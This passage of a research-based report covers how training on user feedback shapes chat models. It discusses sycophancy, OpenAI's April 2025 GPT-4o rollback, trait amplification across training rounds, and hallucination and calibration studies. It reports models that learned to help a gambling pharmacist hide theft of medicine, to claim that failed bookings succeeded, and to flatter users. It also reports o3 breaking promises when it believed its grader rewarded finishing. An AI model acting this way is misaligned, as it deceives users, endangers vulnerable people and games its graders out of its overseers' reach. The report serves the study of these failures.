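- Users in a therapy-style chat wanted approval for a harmful habit, such as drinking or gambling.
- Users who were unsure about trying something risky asked for advice.
- Users with political questions wanted the model to agree with them.
- Users making a booking couldn't see that the booking tool had failed, and tended to give poor ratings when the model admitted it.

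Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. One simulated user, a pharmacist with a gambling addiction, was thinking of taking medicine from work to sell. The trained model called the plan clever and explained how to keep anyone from noticing. With users who were booking trips, it learned to claim that a failed booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the trip might be a bad idea.

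In these runs every user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic, especially for therapy. The team therefore reran the therapy chats with a mix of users, most of whom rewarded sound advice. The model saw a short profile describing each user as independent or easily influenced. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while treating everyone else appropriately.

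So few users may have had this effect partly because the training used only the conversations with the most extreme ratings. About 6% of conversations became positive examples, so if the vulnerable 2% of users gave the highest ratings, they could have supplied up to a third of those examples. Real thumbs ratings are similarly skewed towards users with strong opinions.

The model also learned to tell vulnerable users from others when their profiles differed only in a fondness for red or for blue, and it learned this faster than when the profiles described some users as gullible. In another version, vulnerable and other users began with identical messages, so the model could tell them apart only as the conversation developed. It made more mistakes in this version, behaving harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with others.

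Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first, mixing standard safety examples into every round, had little effect on the therapy model even when such examples made up 75% of the training data. It did improve the model's scores on public benchmarks, but those benchmarks were unreliable anyway, since the model trained with 2% vulnerable therapy users scored no worse on sycophancy and toxicity than the original.

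The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini screen the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried four methods, which used a general instruction, a written set of principles, a five-point scale of harm, and the rejected conversations as negative examples. Screening often reduced the harm, but no method was clearly best. In the booking task, screening stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model discouraged people from booking instead. The screener missed much of the subtler behaviour, even though it had the full record, including the failed bookings, and its instructions stated that hiding an error was deception.

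In the therapy and political conversations, the screener removed most of the harmful examples, but the model still became harmful. It seems to have generalised from the borderline replies that got through. A company that trains on user feedback can't assume that filtering out obviously bad conversations will prevent this.

How often this would happen with real users is much less certain. The booking tool failed every time, and users who followed harmful advice went on to have a good experience, which Williams and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. They wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, and did not try to estimate how common it is. They also cited Wen and colleagues' experiment as supporting evidence from real people, but that experiment is now disputed. Still, the most important result requires only a small group of users who reward replies that are bad for them, and any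 product with millions of users probably has one.

### Whether errors grow from round to round

If a reward model makes the same mistake in every round, the outcome depends largely on which model each round of training starts from. Suppose a chat model uses a flattering style in 20% of its replies, and the reward model scores flattering replies one point higher than plain ones. With a KL penalty of $\beta = 1$, the exact solution to the training objective multiplies the odds of flattery by $e$, about 2.72.

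The odds at 20% are 0.25. One round of training raises them to 0.68, which corresponds to a probability of 40%. If the company continues from this version and also makes it the new reference model, the odds grow by the same factor again, so after $n$ rounds the probability of flattery is

$$p_n = \frac{0.25\,e^n}{1 + 0.25\,e^n}$$

If the company goes back to the original model each time, it repeats the first step and gets 40% in every round. In the table, annotators notice the flattery before the fourth round, and the new reward model scores a flattering reply one point lower than a plain one.

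| Round | Continuing from the last version | Restarting from the original |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 65% | 40% |
| 3 | 83% | 40% |
| 4, with the reward corrected | 65% | 8% |

Restarting limits the damage and makes it much quicker to repair. After the correction, the model that continued training still flatters users more than it did after the first round.

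In practice, a restart rarely removes all the flattery learned in earlier rounds, because Meta also trains each version to imitate replies from recent ones. If the imitation were perfect, a model whose predecessor flattered 40% of the time would also flatter 40% of the time when preference training began, and would finish the round at 65%, the same as without a restart.

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested both kinds of training. "Idempotent" means that repeating an operation has no further effect. They gave small models an artificial trait, such as superstitious optimism about luck or a mystical, emotional style they call "bliss", and then trained each new model on the previous one's output. They used GPT-4o-mini to score the strength of the trait from 1 to 100. They counted the trait as amplified if its score in the fourth cycle or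 later was at least 15 points higher than in the first trained model.

With imitation alone, most traits persisted or faded, and only 12 of 270 runs on model-written documents showed amplification. When a trait grew during supervised fine-tuning, the growth usually disappeared in repeat runs with different random seeds. It recurred in none of ten repeats for luck and five of ten for sycophancy.

Results differed with DPO, where the preferred reply always came from the latest model and the rejected one from the original, as if users always liked the newest version better. When each cycle continued from the last, the luck and bliss traits grew stronger under a wide range of settings and became extreme in some runs. Amplification mostly disappeared when each cycle restarted from the original model. The exception was training on a large dataset with a constant learning rate, and even then the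 trait stopped growing after the second cycle.

This is close to what the worked example predicts, partly because the experiment makes a similar assumption by applying pressure in the same direction in every cycle, however extreme the model has become. Real users might enjoy a little flattery but dislike a lot of it, in which case their feedback would eventually push the other way. The main DPO experiments didn't include sycophancy. The team used small datasets and single-turn conversations, and measured each trait with only 12 questions. Extreme models tended to deteriorate, often into very short sentences, which a company would probably notice. But their coherence scores usually stayed fairly high under DPO, so an automated check on coherence alone might miss it.

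Wolf and colleagues also found restarting better in their simulation, but they suggest a different reason. Their models that continued from the last version had lost much of the variety in their replies, which left later training with few better replies to reinforce. The average gold score of these models never rose above zero in the third or fourth round. Both studies used small models and artificial preferences, but they support restarting for different reasons, which is a fairly good reason for a company to restart when it can afford to.

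Neither study tested Meta's combination of restarting and imitating recent versions. Roe and colleagues found that imitation can preserve a trait and that preference training can strengthen it. A company that does both in every round should therefore check for gradual changes, even if it always restarts from the original parameters.

### Models that learn to follow their grader

The models described so far learned particular habits that happened to score well. A model could also learn a more general habit of working out what its grader rewards and doing that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in OpenAI's o3, using intermediate versions from a reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

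When the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that follows its grader behaves the same as one that follows its developers. To tell them apart, the team trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents. One set claimed that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other claimed the reverse. Each copy then did a coding task in which it had to choose between keeping an explicit promise and finishing the work.

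| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference between the two copies grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late version already broke the promise about 87% of the time before it was given any documents, so believing that the grader rewarded honesty was what changed its behaviour. Its honesty depended heavily on what it had learned about the grader.

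The team ran a similar test with harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 coding evaluations, the model's tendency to follow the grader over users or leadership also rose during training, though the amount varied between evaluations. When the conflict in the documents was between users and leadership, with no grader involved, the results changed comparatively little.

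Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the tasks they tested and note that a model may behave differently in ordinary chat. The training they studied did not use preference fine-tuning on user feedback, so their result doesn't show that thumbs or hearts teach a chat model to follow its grader. It is relevant because OpenAI trains ChatGPT on several kinds of reward, including correctness and user approval, so habits from one kind of training might affect another.

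Companies normally fix a fault by adding examples of it to the next round and training the model to avoid it. This might not work on a model that follows its grader. Højmark and colleagues warn that such a model might learn only that the grader penalises the fault in situations like those examples. It could then pass the company's tests and still misbehave in a conversation that showed no sign of being graded.

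## The flattering ChatGPT update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, then withdrew the update within days because it was too sycophantic. OpenAI then published an unusually detailed account of what went wrong, which makes this the best public case for studying whether a company can train a chat model on its users' approval without teaching it to flatter them.

### From roll-out to rollback

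OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. It expected the change to be subtle, so it didn't announce the update in advance. Over the next two days it watched early usage and feedback, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts and reinforced negative emotions.

Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a chat model receives with every conversation. This requires no retraining, but according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), it affects behaviour less than further training does. On Monday 28 April, OpenAI began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. At the time, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the episode,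 *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

### What had changed in training

The update combined several changes meant to help the model make better use of user feedback, fresher data and memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's "early assessment" was that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

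An invented example shows how changes that are harmless separately can do this. Suppose a user asks whether to quit their job tomorrow, and the model can give a frank reply or a flattering one. The primary signal scores the frank reply 1 point higher, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering reply 2 points higher. If the thumbs signal has weight $w$ and the primary signal has weight $1-w$, the frank reply's overall lead is

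$$(1-w)\times 1 - w\times 2 = 1 - 3w$$

With $w = 0.25$, the frank reply leads by 0.25 points, so training still favours it. Suppose another change halves the frank reply's lead on the primary signal to 0.5 points. Without the thumbs signal, the frank reply still leads. With both changes, its lead is $0.75 \times 0.5 - 0.25 \times 2 = -0.125$, so training favours flattery. A team that tested each change separately would have found the frank reply ahead both times.

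OpenAI knows what it changed and that the new version was more sycophantic than the old one, but its explanation of how the changes led to the sycophancy is more tentative. The post-mortem doesn't mention retraining the model with one change left out, which would be the obvious way to find out which changes mattered. OpenAI thought the user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that memory increased it broadly. It gave no specific reason to suspect the fresher data.

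The reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings is the most plausible cause of the flattery, because a similar reward for Love reactions had made Meta's chat models more cheerful and less helpful.

OpenAI's statements leave it unclear how new the thumbs signal was. OpenAI first said it used thumbs ratings to help teach its models to apply the Model Spec. A few days later, it said it had added the thumbs reward in this update. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models, was surprised that OpenAI had apparently not used the ratings this way before, since it had been collecting them for a couple of years. Both of OpenAI's accounts could be true if it had previously used the ratings for something else, such as choosing training examples.

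### Why OpenAI released it

OpenAI tested the combined model as well as the individual changes, so testing the changes separately can't be the whole explanation. Its offline tests, including those of behaviour, generally looked good. But none of the tests it used for launch decisions measured sycophancy, even though the Model Spec explicitly discouraged it and staff had been discussing the risk of it in GPT-4o for some time. OpenAI was also researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but hadn't yet made that work part of its release process.

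The A/B test also looked good, but this was weaker evidence than it seemed, because OpenAI was using thumbs ratings to judge a model it had just trained on them. More thumbs-up for the new version would show that the training had worked as intended, but not whether the model had won approval by being more useful or by flattering people.

Some of the expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but nobody had specifically asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of these concerns alone. It released the model because the users who had tried it liked it, and later called the decision "the wrong call".

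Willison thought the biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B results overrule the testers, though that is easier to see in hindsight. "Slightly off" is a vague complaint, and a company that held back every version some tester disliked would release very few. A better criticism is that OpenAI had no good way to follow up the complaint. Researchers had been publishing tests of sycophancy since at least 2023, and running one on the old and new versions might have shown a measurable regression.

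### Whether people prefer flattery

OpenAI could fix the problem by giving users' ratings less weight if the cause was a weakened primary reward signal. If people generally prefer flattery, however, their approval is a poor training target no matter how much weight it gets.

Researchers had raised this possibility before the update. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2024), Sharma and colleagues tested five AI assistants for replies that matched the user's views, gave way to the user on factual matters or repeated the user's mistakes, and found that sycophancy was widespread, according to the summary in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026). According to *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026), the study also found that both people and the models trained to predict their preferences often favoured well-written sycophantic replies.

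Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested how flattery affects people. They first measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. In all the posts chosen, the community had decided that the poster was in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. In an example described by The Decoder, someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top human reply said visitors were meant to take their rubbish home, but GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and said it was unfortunate that the park had no bins.

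On ordinary requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and models did so 48% more often. The baseline on the paper's chart suggests this means 48 percentage points, which would put the models at about 87%. However, the researchers counted only replies that clearly approved or disapproved. The median model gave 885 such replies to 3,027 questions, so the figure excludes most of the models' replies.

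Three experiments with 2,405 participants followed. In two of them, participants imagined being someone whom Reddit users had judged to be wrong in one of four conflicts. They then read a reply that either took that person's side or agreed with the Reddit users. One experiment also varied whether the reply was warm or machine-like, and the other varied whether participants believed that a human or an AI had written it. In the third, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o over eight turns. The table compares participants who received sycophantic replies with those who didn't.

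| Experiment | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or machine-like reply | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined conflict, supposed human or AI writer | +43% | −21% |
| Live chat about a real conflict | +25% | −10% |

People also preferred the replies that had this effect. They rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the first and third experiments, they trusted the sycophantic model 6% to 9% more and were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions. Many called it "objective" or "fair". Participants trusted a reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but it influenced their judgement just as much.

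These differences in ratings are modest, but training can amplify even a small preference.

A more serious limitation is that Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition. According to their 2025 preprint, one version of GPT-4o in the live chats had to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Participants may have preferred the first partly because they disliked being condemned by the second. The experiments show that people prefer approval to disapproval, but not that they prefer heavy flattery to an ordinary reply.

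Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, help to separate these. They tested GPT-5.4-mini with its default behaviour and with three different sets of instructions. The "objective" instructions told it to put accuracy first, remain respectful, and keep its answers unless the user gave a good reason to change them. The other two told it to flatter users, one mildly and one strongly. The table gives results from two automated tests. In the second, a simulated user repeatedly pressed the model to change its answers to factual questions.

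| Version of GPT-5.4-mini | Agreed with the user's stated view | Accuracy under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | 54.8% | 81.9% |
| Default | 71.7% | 59.6% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 89.5% | 8.7% |

Nearly 400 people then each used one of the four versions, either to discuss policy questions or to get feedback on emails they had written. They found the objective version, which challenged them, less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. They didn't rate either sycophantic version significantly higher than the default, but each version had only about 50 users in each study, so a small preference for extra flattery could have gone unnoticed.

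However, the default model was already fairly sycophantic. If people rate a model lower for disagreeing, training on their ratings would tend to preserve that sycophancy even if they don't want more of it. This also helps explain why users might approve of an update in an A/B test and then object to it once its flattery became obvious.

Sycophancy also has sources other than users' preferences. Yang and colleagues tested three open model families, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, after each stage of training. Three tests measured agreement with opinions, giving way when challenged, and excessive validation in personal advice. After supervised fine-tuning alone, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of their scores after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

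Yang's result is good evidence against blaming preference training for sycophancy in general, at least in small models. It is weaker evidence about OpenAI's update, which added a reward for user approval to a model already in use. The open models learned from fixed sets of preference pairs, not from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings by people reacting to replies about their own lives. Yang's result also partly conflicts with the earlier comparison of five model lineages, which attributed models' tendency to abandon an answer under pressure largely to later training. In Yang's experiments, the base models abandoned their answers more often than the fine-tuned ones.

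If OpenAI's diagnosis is right, better weighting would probably have prevented the April regression, since the previous version was less sycophantic. But ChatGPT would still have been somewhat sycophantic. Cheng and colleagues got the sycophantic replies for their imagined conflicts from a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, months before the update, without instructing it to flatter.

OpenAI's first remedy was to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, because it thought it had focused too much on short-term feedback. This should help when people later regret being flattered. It would help less if OpenAI measured satisfaction by whether people come back, since Cheng's participants were more inclined to return to the model that flattered them.

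Users' ratings still help find failures because, as OpenAI points out, a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But a thumbs-up is a poor test of sycophancy, since it comes from the person being flattered.

### Sycophancy after the rollback

OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and to include their known limitations.

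OpenAI trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, directly against sycophancy by scoring the model's replies to realistic conversations for it and using the score as a reward signal. This added a standard that doesn't depend on whether the user was pleased, which giving thumbs ratings less weight would not do.

On a fixed set of conversations, GPT-5's main chat model had a sycophancy score of 0.052, 64% lower than the 0.145 for the most recent GPT-4o, the version in use after the rollback. The GPT-5 version that reasons before answering scored 0.040. In early A/B tests on real traffic, sycophantic replies were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users than with the same GPT-4o.

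The A/B figures are more convincing because they come from a random sample of replies to real users. But OpenAI called them preliminary and gave only the relative change, so readers can't tell how common sycophancy was before or after. GPT-5's training is another reason for caution. If similar graders supplied both the reward and the test results, the model may partly have learned to avoid the kinds of flattery those graders recognise.

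Independent results suggest that much sycophancy remained. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models, including GPT-5, and The Decoder notes that even the least sycophantic model validated users far more often than people did.

OpenAI had planned to retire GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5, but some users protested, and within days Sam Altman, the chief executive, agreed to keep it for paying customers. OpenAI (2026) later said that some of these users needed more time to move their work to a new model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth". The company used this feedback in developing GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and let users adjust how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT was.

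OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, when only 0.1% of users were choosing it each day. That figure probably understates the model's appeal, since OpenAI had restored it only for paying customers. Users protested again. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that some people tried to recreate the model through OpenAI's service for developers. One user wrote that other models could say "I love you", but only GPT-4o had made them feel it.

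These people did not necessarily want flattery, since a warm reply can still disagree with the user. In Cheng's experiment, whether people thought they were in the right depended on whether the reply took their side, and a warmer tone made no significant difference. But it may be hard to train a model to be warmer without also making it more sycophantic. *Pander Score* (2026) cites an April 2026 paper in *Nature* titled *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. A company that makes its model warmer because users ask for it should therefore test it again for sycophancy.

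OpenAI doesn't always publish the results of its sycophancy tests. Its August 2026 system card for GPT-5.6 has no section on sycophancy, though it still reports on emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT, for which OpenAI had introduced new tests with its October 2025 update. The two problems may overlap, but a model can discourage users from depending on it and still praise their bad plans.

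Naveed and Fain's results, published in November 2026, are among the most recent outside measurements. They cover a small model older than GPT-5.6, so they may not describe what most ChatGPT users now get. They also can't show whether sycophancy has risen or fallen since GPT-5, because OpenAI used a different test. Even small differences between tests can matter. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites evidence that measured sycophancy changes substantially when the user's message is a question instead of an assertion.

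The comparison within Naveed and Fain's study is more reliable because every version used the same underlying model. Instructions alone raised its accuracy under pressure from 59.6% to 81.9%, though users liked it less. So the default model gave in to pressure on many questions it could have answered correctly, and a developer could have prevented much of this without retraining it.

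## Effects on hallucination

A model can hallucinate in answer to a neutral question, for example by inventing a court case, whereas a sycophantic reply usually defers to something the user has said. Every model has gaps in its knowledge before it receives any feedback. Preference fine-tuning mainly affects whether the model fills a gap with a guess or acknowledges it, and how confident the reply sounds.

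### How training can reward guessing

Annotators may prefer a wrong answer because it is better written. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan et al., 2026) gives the example of two replies to a question about the capital of Australia. One is a fluent sentence naming Sydney, "its largest and most iconic city", and the other just says Canberra. If an annotator picks Sydney because of the style, the preference pair doesn't record that reason, so training reinforces both the style and the error. The risk is greatest when annotators can't check the answer, and people also miss more errors in assertive replies.

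The way developers score tests also encourages guessing. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, summarise an argument by Kalai and colleagues (2025) that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of guessing someone's birthplace correctly. If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, guessing earns 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. Under this scoring, guessing earns more on average whenever the model has any chance of being right.

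If a wrong answer instead costs $c$ points, a guess that is right with probability $p$ earns on average

$$E = p - c(1-p)$$

If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses $c$ points, and abstaining scores zero, then a guess with probability $p$ of being right has a positive expected score only when $p > c/(1+c)$. With $c = 1$, guessing helps only when the model is more likely to be right than wrong, and a guess with a 20% chance of being right loses 0.6 points on average. The same arithmetic applies to rewards in training, so a company that rewards correct answers and treats wrong answers and abstentions alike trains its model to answer every question.

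Supervised fine-tuning can teach a model to guess even when every example is accurate. If an annotator's answer contains a fact the model never learned in pre-training, the model can't produce that answer from memory, so training on it rewards the model for making specific statements without any basis. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona et al., 2024) tested this by varying how many of the training examples contained facts new to the model. The model learned those examples more slowly than familiar ones, and the more of them it learned, the more it hallucinated about things it had previously known.

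Meta's AI characters may run this risk, because the model behind them learns partly from larger models, which presumably know more. Meta's main production metrics wouldn't reveal the problem.

### Confidence before and after fine-tuning

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence should be correct. Calibration is separate from accuracy, because a model that is right only half the time is still perfectly calibrated if its confidence is always 50%. Good calibration helps people decide which answers to check.

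Researchers can measure a model's confidence by using the probability it assigns to the words of its answer, asking it to state a percentage, or looking for hedging in its wording. These measures can disagree, and users normally see only the text.

According to Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and later training harms their calibration even when it improves accuracy. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 documented this effect of RLHF. But Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the public reports on nine more recent models, including GPT-5.5.

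Outside researchers can measure calibration in open models. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five base models with the fine-tuned chat versions their developers released. The models had 7 to 14 billion parameters and answered 22,267 short factual questions. The team defined a confident error as a wrong answer whose tokens had an average probability of at least 95%. One such error named Ian Fleming as the author of *The Spy Who Came in from the Cold*. Two annotators checked 500 confident errors and confirmed that 98.6% were real mistakes.

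The table gives the number of confident errors, followed by the share of all confident answers that were wrong, calculated from the team's counts.

| Model | Confident errors, base | Confident errors, chat | Share wrong, base | Share wrong, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 1,366 | 3.9% | 24.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 1,768 | 2.6% | 25.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 | 596 | 2.6% | 10.7% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 | 560 | 3.2% | 10.5% |
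| Qwen3-14B | 104 | 2,061 | 3.7% | 23.5% |

The number of confident errors rose by a factor of 10 to 35, partly because the chat models were confident more often in general, including when they were right. The share of confident answers that were wrong adjusts for this. If a model is calibrated, no more than 5% of its answers with at least 95% confidence should be wrong. All five base models meet this standard, but none of the chat models do.

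The exact multiples are unreliable because the paper's tables are inconsistent. For Qwen3-8B, confident errors rise from 50 to 1,768 (35-fold) in one table and from 92 to 924 (tenfold) in another. The tables also differ on whether fine-tuning raised or lowered overall accuracy, but confident errors rise steeply in all of them.

Huang and colleagues tested chat models without the chat format, the special markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply. Confident errors in the Mistral-7B chat model fell from 1,630 to 864, compared with 63 for the base model. Removing the format therefore eliminated about half of the increase for Mistral-7B, and it eliminated about two thirds for Qwen3-8B and 85% for Llama 3 8B. These figures suggest that the format matters more than Huang and colleagues conclude, since they attribute most of the increase to changes in the models' parameters and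 a smaller part to the format. Fine-tuning is still responsible, because it taught the models how to respond to that format. But a test that leaves out the format could make a chat model look much better calibrated than it is for users.

Tülu 3, a family of open models based on Llama 3.1 8B, provides the most useful comparison because its developers released a version after each training stage. Answers were about three tokens long at every stage, so differences in length can't explain the changes in confidence.

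| Stage just completed | Confident errors | Share of confident answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 63 | 4.2% |
| SFT | 258 | 8.0% |
| DPO | 621 | 11.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 852 | 13.5% |

SFT quadrupled confident errors. DPO then added more of them than any other stage, and the last stage, which used no preference judgements, added others. Preference fine-tuning therefore seems to be one of several causes of confident errors.

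Huang and colleagues suggest that DPO contributes to hallucination because its loss keeps falling as the gap between the chosen and rejected replies grows, so training continues to widen the gap even when the model has no relevant knowledge. They tried limiting the gap, with a lower limit where the original model was less certain. After eight passes through the same preference pairs, Mistral-7B made 2,409 confident errors with ordinary DPO and 1,559 with the limited version. After one pass, the difference was only 2.4%, so the limit would help mainly when a company trains on the same data many times.

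Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, compared several reasoning models, which companies train to work through a problem before answering, with ordinary chat models from the same families. The reasoning models hallucinated more on three tests. Li and Ng examined 200 questions that DeepSeek's ordinary model had answered correctly and its reasoning model had got wrong, and traced most of the errors to false steps in the reasoning.

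Li and Ng attribute hallucination to rewards that depend only on the final answer. If a model has a 1% chance of answering a question correctly, most attempts get no reward and a few produce a large signal, so the random variation in the signal is about ten times its average. If the model always gives the same wrong answer, every attempt gets zero reward and training has nothing to reinforce. They also argue that this training has to keep the model's answers varied enough to find the right one, and that the variety itself produces hallucinations.

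Huang's results fit the argument about repeated wrong answers better than the one about variety. Tülu 3's first words became less varied at every stage, while its confident errors rose. When Huang's team sampled the chat models ten more times on questions they had got confidently wrong, 68.4% of the errors were stable, meaning the same false answer came back. Rewards for correct final answers are least able to fix these errors, and users can't easily catch them by asking again.

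### Relabelling preferences for accuracy

A company can correct preference pairs that reward false answers. Chaduvula and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini label each reply in a public preference dataset as factual or hallucinated. Whenever the preferred reply was hallucinated and the rejected one was factual, they swapped the two. They also generated extra false replies to give the training data enough clear contrasts, and ended up with 45,000 pairs.

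Their method, F-DPO, also changes the loss. Let $m$ be how much training has increased the log of the chosen reply's odds against the rejected one. Ordinary DPO minimises $-\log \sigma(\beta m)$, and F-DPO minimises

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta(m - \lambda \Delta h)\big)$$

Here $\Delta h$ is 1 if the chosen reply is factual and the rejected one is hallucinated, and 0 if both have the same label. The number $\lambda$ sets how much extra separation training requires between a factual reply and a hallucinated one. The main experiments used $\lambda = 100$, which is large enough that training never stops pushing the two replies in such a pair apart.

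The team started with seven chat models and had GPT-4o-mini score their replies for accuracy from 0 to 10. The table gives the share of replies that scored below 5.

| Model | Before training | Ordinary DPO | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.072 | 0.080 | 0.008 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.072 | 0.092 | 0.068 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.424 | 0.302 | 0.084 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.258 | 0.290 | 0.154 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.182 | 0.238 | 0.082 |
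| Gemma-2-2B | 0.098 | 0.142 | 0.116 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.432 | 0.400 | 0.300 |

Ordinary DPO raised the hallucination rate in five of the seven models. Some of these increases are tiny. Every rate is a multiple of 0.002, which suggests a test of 500 prompts, so the increase for Qwen2.5-14B would be four replies. F-DPO led to a lower hallucination rate than ordinary DPO in every model, although Gemma-2-2B's rate was still slightly higher than before training.

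The changed loss reduced hallucination more than the swapping did. For Qwen3-8B, swapping alone lowered ordinary DPO's hallucination rate from 0.302 to 0.280, while the changed loss alone lowered it to 0.150. Evidently, training had to favor true replies more strongly as well as remove the mistaken preferences.

The main weakness of the study is that GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and graded the results. A model could have learned to repeat GPT-4o-mini's mistakes and still scored well. The study reports a correlation of 0.8 between GPT-4o-mini's scores and human ratings on a sample of replies. TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions with fixed answers, also provides some independent evidence of improvement. Qwen2.5-14B chose the right option 50.0% of the time before training, 47.2% after ordinary DPO and 58.5% after F-DPO. This gain is much smaller than the ninefold reduction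 in the main results.

F-DPO and Huang's limit also have opposing aims. Chaduvula and colleagues train the model to separate true replies from false ones as far as possible, while Huang's team found that large gaps come with overconfidence. The two methods might work together, since F-DPO widens the gap only where a label marks which reply is true. But its main results measure how often models are wrong, not how confident they are, so F-DPO could reduce errors while making the remaining ones harder to notice.

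### Rewards for admitting ignorance, and search

Another remedy is to reward a model for admitting that it can't answer. For GPT-5, OpenAI made some training tasks partly or wholly impossible, for example by disabling the search tool or removing an image that the user asked about, and rewarded the reasoning version for saying so. In OpenAI's tests with missing images, 9% of its replies were deceptive, compared with 87% for o3, the previous reasoning model. With broken search tools, the rates were 11% for GPT-5 and 61% for o3.

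The improvement was smaller on questions that had no good answer. On AbstentionBench, a public test of such questions, GPT-5 recognised 53% of the questions it should have declined, compared with 44% for o3. Training on missing images and broken tools may not transfer well to questions that contain a false assumption.

The ranking of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models depends on whether wrong answers are penalized. OpenAI tested them without web access on SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, so it almost never declined. The GPT-5 version answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and apparently declined the other half. By accuracy alone, o4-mini is slightly better. If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer −1 and a declined question 0, o4-mini averages −0.51 per question and the GPT-5 version averages −0.04.

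These rewards don't come from users' approval, which is probably an advantage, because a person who wants an answer may well dislike being told there isn't one.

Search can supply knowledge the model lacks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant* (2026) gives the example of a question about the biggest baseball signing of the 2025–26 off-season. GPT-5.2 Instant named Juan Soto, whose contract was from the year before, while GPT-5.3 Instant gave a current answer. Li and Ng suggest using evidence during training too. Their method checks each sentence of a model's reasoning against a source, adding to the reward if the source supports the sentence and subtracting from it if the source contradicts the sentence. This gives the model useful feedback even when its final answer is wrong.

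### ChatGPT from version to version

The clearest public figures on hallucination in ordinary ChatGPT use come from the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI gave several models prompts representative of real conversations, allowed them to search, and had a grading model with web access look for false claims. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart of the results, contains these rates:

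| Model | Claims that were wrong | Replies with a major error | Correct claims per reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
| GPT-5, main chat model | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5, reasoning model | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |

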